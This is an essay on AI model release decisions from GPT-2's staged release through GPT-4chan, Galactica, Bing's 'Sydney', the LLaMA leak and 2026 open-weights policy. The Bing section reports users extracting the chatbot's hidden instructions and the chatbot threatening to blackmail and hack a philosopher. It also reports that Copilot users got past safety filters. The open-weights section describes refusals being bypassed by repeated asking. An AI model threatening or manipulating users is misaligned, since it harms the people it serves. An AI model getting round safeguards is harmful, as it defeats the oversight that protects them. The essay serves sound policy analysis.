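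OpenAI had also disclosed information that a security researcher might withhold. Howard observed that the hard part in the history of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all. The announcement did that, and the accompanying paper described the method.

### Two articles in The Gradient

Zhang's article in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, argued for release by dividing dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. A nuclear weapon harms people whether or not they know about it, so governments have to restrict the materials and the knowledge. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could erase murdered rivals from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let high school students do the same and did little harm, in Zhang's view because everyone knows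 about it. Publishing GPT-2 would spread awareness further than a research blog could, and would let other scientists check and build on the work.

Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about a herd of unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang softened his criticism of the samples after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page. If OpenAI still believed that the model was risky, Zhang wanted it to name a date in the near future for publishing it.

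Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was less worried about long articles than about astroturfing, the practice of faking public support. Somebody had flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. People could tell they were fake because they followed almost the same template, but a language model could word each one differently. Comments are also short, so a model that contradicts itself over several sentences could still write them convincingly.

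Critics had called GPT-2 a minor advance, and Zelikman answered by pointing to its result on LAMBADA, a test in which a program must predict a word that depends on a long passage before it. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from. GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. Zelikman granted that most of this gain came from more data and computing power, but he thought it valuable to learn what those alone could achieve.

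The two disagree most about awareness. Someone who learns that photographs can be faked can still rely on what other people tell her, but if she learns that any comment may come from a machine, she has to doubt the main way people tell each other things. Zelikman considered the possible adjustments and found a drawback in each. Websites could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, which would harden echo chambers. They could write longer and more complicated posts, but that would work only until models learned to do the same.

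Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about what to do in practice than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay, and Zelikman expected a copy of the model to be online within months whatever OpenAI did. Zelikman also conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own. He argued for withholding the model largely to set a precedent, because he thought researchers and legislators should work out their rules on an example with limited consequences before a more dangerous system arrived.

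### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. In May it adopted a procedure it called staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and a first study of detection |
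| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a sample contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detection program |

The August date comes from Wikipedia's *GPT-2*, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) covered the final release on 5 November. Older accounts give the first two sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters because OpenAI had miscounted. It corrected the figures in its public code repository, *gpt-2* (2019).

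The four models shared a design and differed mainly in size, so each could serve as a weaker preview of the next. In May OpenAI listed the factors it had considered before publishing the second, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish an equivalent, and how much demand existed for harmless uses.

By August, OpenAI had four outside research partners working with versions of the model that the public did not have. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model's output. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether the model's text remained detectable after fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen kind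 of writing.

OpenAI itself considered the 355-million-parameter version much less open to misuse than the full model, so even if there were few signs over the summer that people were misusing the smaller model, that was weak evidence of what they would do with the larger one.

### What the partners and OpenAI found

OpenAI published its results in August, in a technical report on release strategies and the social impacts of language models and a post summarising it, and added further results in November. The August report cited research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

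In November OpenAI published credibility scores out of 10 for three of the sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Although the August result had made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models in general, the November scores made it more willing to release the full model, which scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million model.

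That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it compares each model only with the one OpenAI had already released. If the steps are small enough, each one will look harmless, however large the total change. Setting a limit in advance, such as a score above which the releases would stop, would have avoided this problem. OpenAI's public posts list many considerations but no such limit.

Machine-written text proved hard to detect reliably. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while current methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. Even a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will flag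 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human-written. At 99.9%, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed support from human judgment and from metadata, the information about where a text came from.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could use the model this way, but the researchers found none who had. OpenAI's own monitoring found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its detection results are another reason for caution, since a competent campaign of fake comments would have been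 hard for anyone to spot.

OpenAI learned nothing that made it stop the staged release. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI went ahead with the full release partly to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". This showed that a developer could complete such a plan, but not whether OpenAI would have stopped if a partner had reported worrying findings. OpenAI also chose the partners, judged their findings and made the decision, so nobody outside the company could overrule it.

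### The replication argument

The objection that most weakened OpenAI's position was that others could build GPT-2 themselves. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with "more than five groups" that had already done so (VentureBeat reported five). By then, the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

OpenAI replied that a group able to build a model can still decide not to publish it. Several developers made that choice. Hugging Face did not release a large version of its conversational model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, which generates and detects fake news. Connor Leahy, then a student, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trying to match GPT-2. After discussing it with people who disagreed with him, he announced in *Addendum: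 Evaluation of My Model* (2019) that he would keep it private. He conceded that it was weaker than GPT-2, but thought that publishing it would undermine his message.

Withholding a model works only if every group that can build it holds back, because a single release makes it available to everyone. If six groups can build a model and each independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing it, the chance that all six hold back is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In GPT-2's case, the groups were not independent. They talked to OpenAI and watched one another, which probably improved the odds for a while.

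In August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in a post titled *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. Vanya Cohen had only recently finished a master's degree. Wikipedia puts the cost of the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate for a single training run.

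Cohen also argued that withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he pointed out that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI came close to conceding this in November, when it gave easier detection as a reason for publishing the weights.

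The argument depends heavily on cost. A master's graduate could help rebuild GPT-2, but far fewer groups can pay what it now costs to develop a leading model. Those that can are mostly rich companies and governments, the actors Howard and Zelikman feared in 2019.

### A false alarm or a rehearsal

In 2019, GPT-2 did not lead to the flood of fake text that people had feared. The delay in releasing the full model probably did little to prevent it, since the 774-million-parameter version was public from August and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's. More likely, GPT-2 was still too unreliable to save propagandists much work. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such programs grew more coherent.

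The nine months produced the partner studies, the collection of sample texts, the detection program and a contract that other laboratories could copy. Some of this might have come sooner if everyone had been able to download the model. But an immediate full release could not have provided an example of a laboratory waiting, and several people valued the case mainly for that example. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an association to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the experiment had been useful because it made researchers debate how to publish risky work. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but that later projects would now see it as an option. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's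 policy director, said that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that a laboratory had to create them where none existed.

Both sides in later disputes have cited GPT-2. Sceptics call it a false alarm and argue that, because a developer hinted at danger and nothing much happened, the public should discount the next warning. This argument mistakes the headline for OpenAI's forecast, when OpenAI had said it was unsure. GPT-2's failure to cause a disaster is also weak evidence about a later model with different abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

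Those who see the staged release as a rehearsal can point to parts of the procedure that later developers have reused, such as early access for outside testers and a published account of the risks. But a rehearsal does little harm only if people know it is one. Much of the public heard in February 2019 that the danger was real, and a developer with a stronger reason to withhold a model now has to explain why its case is different.

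OpenAI soon changed its practice with GPT-3, a model 117 times larger than GPT-2, giving customers access through an API without publishing the weights. Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis* that OpenAI presented the model in May 2020 with no blog post or media campaign, and that researchers showed remarkably little interest. Zhang had hoped that 2019 would not mark a turn from open to closed research, but at OpenAI it largely did. In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* (2025), Lambert welcomed the company's plan to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

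Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then told Reddit users that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded. Critics in 2019 had suspected OpenAI of withholding a model for commercial advantage, but an email from October 2022 suggests that Altman saw a commercial advantage in releasing one. He proposed to OpenAI's board that the company soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

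## GPT-4chan, Galactica and Bing, 2022–2023: released, then pulled back

OpenAI studied the possible harms of GPT-2 before it published each larger version. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, Meta and Microsoft each released a language model first, and restrictions followed within days.

A serious argument for releasing systems this way is that a developer learns about a system's faults soonest when many people use it. A company's few testers mostly look for the problems they expect, while the far larger public will try things nobody planned for. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

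Suppose a chatbot turns hostile in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that tries 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing this happen, whereas a million users with one conversation each will see it about 100 times. But releasing the chatbot to find the fault is worth it only if the developer doesn't already know about it, users notice and report it, and those 100 conversations do little harm.

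### GPT-4chan

Kilcher, an AI researcher who explains new papers on YouTube, started from GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download. He trained it further on more than three million threads from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users post racist and antisemitic messages. He then had bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, post on the board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, about half within 24 hours, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022).

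Users grew suspicious because somebody apparently in the Seychelles was posting all over the board at once. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes them trying to distinguish the bots from federal agents, whom they always suspect of being on the board. After users identified the bots, Kilcher adjusted them and sent them back in.

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project and put the weights on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why he had let the model post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that he thought the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But his company had kept the model available because researchers could learn from it, provided that Kilcher warned people about its problems and that visitors could not run it on the page.

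Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, because it exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to hateful text without their consent. She wanted researchers to apply for access to the model and sign an agreement, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher asked her to name one concrete harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

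This is an argument about marginal risk, and its harmless baseline was GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld three years earlier. Kilcher had a point, since he had not published the code for the bots and most websites make automatic posting harder than 4chan does. Kurenkov answered that a model already tuned to produce hate speech saves an abuser work. He also thought it absurd to demand proof of harm within days, and compared this to publishing a malware kit and then pointing out that nobody had used it yet.

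Hugging Face hurriedly built a gate to restrict access, and Delangue announced it on 7 June (Fortune, 2022). Soon afterwards the company stopped downloads entirely. Its staff explained in *Conditions for availability*, another discussion on the site, that they would block the model indefinitely because they could find no licence or gate that would limit it to research. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and Hugging Face had no control over copies on the Internet Archive. The staff also disclosed that Kilcher had contacted them weeks before the release, and acknowledged that they should have asked him to wait.

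On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a letter condemning the deployment. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio; Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research; and Joelle Pineau, a managing director at Meta AI. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They objected to Kilcher passing off the output as human on a board linked to white-supremacist violence.

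The release revealed little about the model, because Kilcher had already warned in its documentation that it would probably produce hate speech. He did report the surprising result that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But Kurenkov pointed out that all these models do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The extra training may have raised GPT-4chan's score by making its answers more random, in which case training GPT-J on gibberish would have raised the score further. Kilcher said he had meant to show that the test was flawed, but he could have done that without posting on 4chan.

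### Galactica

Meta's researchers had a much more respectable purpose, which was to help scientists who could no longer keep up with the literature. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on a curated collection that included 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and protein sequences. The researchers hoped it would write reviews and encyclopedia articles and find hidden connections between studies. They had used it to help write their own paper, including the abstract.

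Galactica scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. This was a clear research advance, but a reference work that gets almost a third of its equations wrong is of little use to someone who cannot check them.

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022. Scientists soon complained that it stated falsehoods convincingly. Some were gross errors and others as small as a wrong date or reference, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science*. Enric Domingo, a machine-learning engineer who at first liked the tool, found that it gave references only in encyclopedia articles, and suspected even those were inaccurate or incomplete. The computer scientist Michael Black warned that its text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect, as Silicon Republic reported. The demo's content filters also blocked legitimate scientific requests,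 such as one for text about AIDS, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*.

Meta switched off the Galactica demo on 17 November 2022. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article in The Conversation, reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained about the public response. He wrote on Twitter that people could no longer have some fun by casually misusing the demo, and asked whether the critics were happy.

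LeCun's irritation is understandable. Nobody had shown that a false paper from the demo had appeared in a journal, and critics were judging a research project by the worst text they could get from it. But Meta had invited everyone to try the demo and presented it as a new way to access scientific knowledge. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supported the research but said Meta should have assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo.

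Meta also knew about Galactica's main fault in advance. The model's documentation, *Galactica 120B* (Meta AI, 2022), cautioned developers against using the model in products without safeguards because language models can hallucinate, or make things up. Users showed how convincing the mistakes looked to people who had not read the warning. Meta could have learned much of this by asking a few dozen scientists to question the model about their own fields.

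Withdrawing the demo did little to stop deliberate misuse, because Meta left the models available to researchers. Casual visitors lost access, but someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could still run the model without Meta's filters.

Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but reached about 100 million users within two months. Galactica may have been received worse partly because the companies had set different expectations. An invented reference is more embarrassing in a tool for scientists than in a general chatbot that people were trying out for fun.

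### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft opened it to a limited group of testers from a waiting list. Within days some of them got it to reveal its hidden instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney.

The chatbot could become hostile when people asked it about these instructions or about itself. It compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). O'Brien knew the program could not think or feel, but he found the exchange deeply unsettling.

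The conversation that drew the most attention was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Over two hours, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. A week earlier Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, but he took that back in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published on 16 February. Two days later, Mollman (2023) described in Fortune how Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public.

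Microsoft had already reported on the chatbot's first week of testing in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. The company had testers in more than 169 countries, and 71% of them had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. In conversations of 15 or more questions, however, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone Microsoft did not want. The company suspected that long conversations made the model lose track of which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It used the argument for iterative deployment to defend the release, writing that this kind of development "can't be done solely in the lab".

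On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns in a conversation and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and its answer. The post announcing this, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A limit that affected few people could therefore prevent many of the worst exchanges. Microsoft then raised the limit in steps, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported that it had reached 15 turns a conversation and 150 a day.

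Of the three releases, Bing is the best evidence for early release. Users found a fault and published it, and Microsoft responded within days, which it could do because it hosted the model itself. Some people complained that the chatbot had become useless, and a few claimed that it was conscious and that Microsoft had lobotomised it.

But Microsoft probably did not need the public to find this fault. Roose found it alone in two hours, and a tester paid to hold long, personal conversations would probably have found it too. If Microsoft's testers mostly asked short questions about search results, hiring more of them would not have helped, because the fault appeared in long, personal conversations.

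Microsoft may also have had a warning. It had tested a version of Sydney in India, and in November 2022 somebody using the name Deepa Gupta posted an exchange with the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and called the user "irrelevant and doomed". If the exchange is genuine, a user had reported the problem about eleven weeks before the launch. Early release works only if somebody at the company reads such reports and has the authority to act on them.

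The limits also did not remove the underlying behaviour. In February 2024, some users got the same product, by then called Copilot, to threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters.

### When early release works

Sydney's hostility exposed a fault in the model but did little harm, because the chatbot could do little besides search the web and display text. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him, but it had no means of doing either. An agent with access to his email might have caused real damage before anyone reported it. A fault that is harmless in a chatbot may therefore become harmful once the model can send messages or run programs.

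The harm must also be visible. Users of /pol/ noticed Kilcher's bots because the bots posted so much, and a bot that wrote ten messages a day might have gone unnoticed for months. A false paper that passes peer review or a campaign of fake public comments can succeed without anyone complaining. A developer who hears of no abuse may then wrongly conclude that there is none. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

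The harm must also be reversible. Microsoft could change its chatbot overnight, but nobody can recall published weights or undo the theft of a password that a criminal stole with a model's help.

A developer also can't learn by trial and error when a single failure could be a disaster. In the example at the start of this section, discovering a fault justifies 100 hostile conversations. If each conversation instead gave somebody a working attack on a hospital's network, the harm would be far too great, however much the developer learned.

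Defenders of early release can fairly reply that waiting has drawbacks too. A laboratory may keep a system private for months and still miss what the first thousand users would have found, and the public learns less about what is coming. Sydney alarmed people in a way a technical report probably would not have. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation when he asked the US Senate for stronger regulation that July.

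In 2026, leading developers did not apply the argument to every model. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before widening access, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI, which gave the argument its best-known name, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Choosing the first users limits misuse, but a smaller group is more likely to miss rare faults. If the partners hold 10,000 conversations, they have about a 37% chance of missing a fault that appears in one in 10,000 conversations.

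## LLaMA, 2023: the leak and the dispute over open weights

On 24 February 2023, a week after Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta chose a middle course between hosting the models and publishing them. It approved researchers' applications case by case and sent them the weights under a licence that forbade commercial use.

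Meta argued in its announcement that few researchers could study large language models because training and running them took so many resources, and that this slowed work on problems such as bias and misinformation. It described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

### A leak within about a week

On 3 March somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download LLaMA as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their computers. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. This was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta sent copyright complaints to have copies taken down, but by then the file had spread across the internet.

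Any approved recipient could pass the file on, so the leak required no break-in at Meta. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, told people to expect personalised spam and phishing, and called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea", as quoted in Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, accepted that the risks were real but argued that earlier open models had done far more good than harm. It also said that the leak favoured criminals, who would use LLaMA anyway, over researchers at Stanford, who had trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions but were holding back their weights while they talked to Meta.

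### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023) asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. The senators worried about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Hawley's office. Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* reported that they accused the company of failing to make "any meaningful risk assessment".

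The letter only asked Meta for information, but supporters of open-source AI saw it as a threat because Congress was considering how to regulate AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "open science", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta also published an account of its safety tests and a list of forbidden uses, which partly answered the complaint about risk assessment. But it widened access to the model, while the senators had seemed to want tighter limits.

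Zuckerberg argued that more people could find and fix problems in an open model. In a public letter a year later, he added two business reasons. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way it already depended on Apple's rules for phones. The leak probably made the decision to release the models openly easier, since the old licence now restricted only people who chose to follow it.

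### The arguments over open weights

The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can undo it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, says this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous abilities. Supporters of open weights see permanence as a benefit, because a hospital, for example, can build its software on a downloaded model knowing that the developer can't alter or discontinue it. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, this benefit does not make up for being unable to withdraw it. A better reply to the objection is that permanence matters only if the model adds a serious danger, and nobody had shown that LLaMA did.

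People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, only occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI. Defenders of open weights reply that jailbreaks work on closed models too, though a company that hosts its model can still respond to them. A developer can also choose weak safeguards whether or not it publishes the weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attempted hacking tasks for government testers before anyone outside Moonshot had the weights.

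Meta's original argument was that researchers outside the large companies need the weights. AISI's staff use them for some safety research. Critics answer that developers can give researchers access without giving it to everyone. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, examined such alternatives and suggested that for some future models the risks of publishing could outweigh the benefits. One alternative, sending the weights only to approved people, failed to contain LLaMA. Letting researchers work on the developer's servers is safer, but the developer then decides which studies go ahead, including studies that might embarrass it.

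Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that researchers can use it. The files of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup has at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Few university departments have that many chips.

Another argument for open weights is that closed models concentrate power. If three companies own the best models, they set the prices, decide what the models will discuss and can cut off any customer. Many companies can host an open model, so they compete on price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Xinhua, China's state news agency, makes a global version of the argument in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which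 describes the Western approach as an oligopoly that keeps AI's benefits in a few countries.

Low prices also help attackers, as AISI's example shows. Open weights also spread the use of a model more than the ability to make one. Very few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, and any of them can stop publishing weights. Meta, which did more than anyone to popularise open weights, released its Muse Spark model without them in April 2026. Zuckerberg had written the previous summer that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. But on 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower the barriers for open models.

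His appeal drew on the argument that rivals abroad will publish anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley in June 2026 while the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its models. According to the argument, if American companies hold back, the world will build on Chinese models and the danger will arrive regardless. This is the replication argument from the GPT-2 dispute, applied to countries instead of laboratories. It is strongest where the rival's model is just as capable and already available. If the rival is six months behind, holding back still delays the danger by six months. The argument also assumes that the rival will keep publishing, which became less certain in October 2026.

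### Marginal risk

Several of these disagreements depend on how much a release adds to existing dangers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for estimating this. Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year, and that the number rises to 1,050 after a company publishes a model. If they used the model in 400 of those attacks but would have managed 350 of them with other tools, the marginal risk is 50 attacks a year. Counting all 400 would exaggerate the harm, but dismissing it because attacks already happened would ignore the 50 additional ones.

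*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. The table applies them to Kimi K3, using test results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results days before Moonshot released the model's weights in July 2026. The main test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

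| Step | Kimi K3 and a small company's network |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal who already has a way into the network uses the model to take over the rest of it |
| Estimate the existing risk | GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, reaches step 11 on average. The best US closed models reach step 28.5 with their safeguards off, but the public versions have them on |
| List the existing defences | Software updates, monitoring and staff who answer alarms; on closed models, also classifiers and account bans |
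| Find evidence of added risk | Kimi K3 reaches step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts |
| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | A company with security staff can close the gaps the model uses. A small one may have nobody to do it |
| State the uncertainties | The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its builders put there on purpose |

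One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert someone. The release therefore seems to add some danger for companies with poor security, and much less for those that monitor their networks.

Someone worried about new attacks on Chrome has less reason to object to the release than someone who advises small businesses. The two institutes also had models write attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The most serious attacks make the target run the attacker's own code. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 of 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

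Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also thought that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps of misuse. For example, evidence that a model can write a phishing email doesn't contradict evidence that email filters catch most phishing.

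The choice of baseline can determine the answer in advance. Kimi K3 adds nothing compared with a closed model whose safeguards are off, but criminals can't simply get a closed model without safeguards. The baseline also rises with every release. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn. Comparing each model only with the previous one would repeat the weakness in OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, so evaluators should also compare each model with those available on a fixed date.

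Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because other people keep training the model after that. They recommend setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. In their scheme, a model that surpassed the best closed ones would need the most thorough testing before release, including an outside audit.

### What governments have done

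President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study open weights. The NTIA assessed their marginal risk and reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them, but it did not declare them safe. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and be ready to act, possibly by restricting some models.

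President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models, partly because they could spread American technology and values. Part of the monitoring continues at CAISI, which tests important Chinese models but cannot stop Chinese companies from releasing them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

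American companies have lobbied to keep open weights available. By 3 August 2026, over 270 organisations had signed a letter, dated 24 July, urging policymakers to avoid premature limits on open weights (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

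The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would help developers plan, but it would also put pressure on the evaluators, who must be free to reject a model. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models may be both strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

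The most concrete proposal of late 2026 came from China, whose commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 16 October that would require a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. No released Chinese model met the first condition, since the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount, but four met the second, including Kimi K3.

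According to ChinaTalk, these controls on large models mainly protect intellectual property, so Beijing might restrict open weights for reasons that have little to do with misuse. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that access through apps and APIs would remain free. The draft also exempts weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly. Public consultation was due to end on 15 November, and exporters had to register in the meantime.

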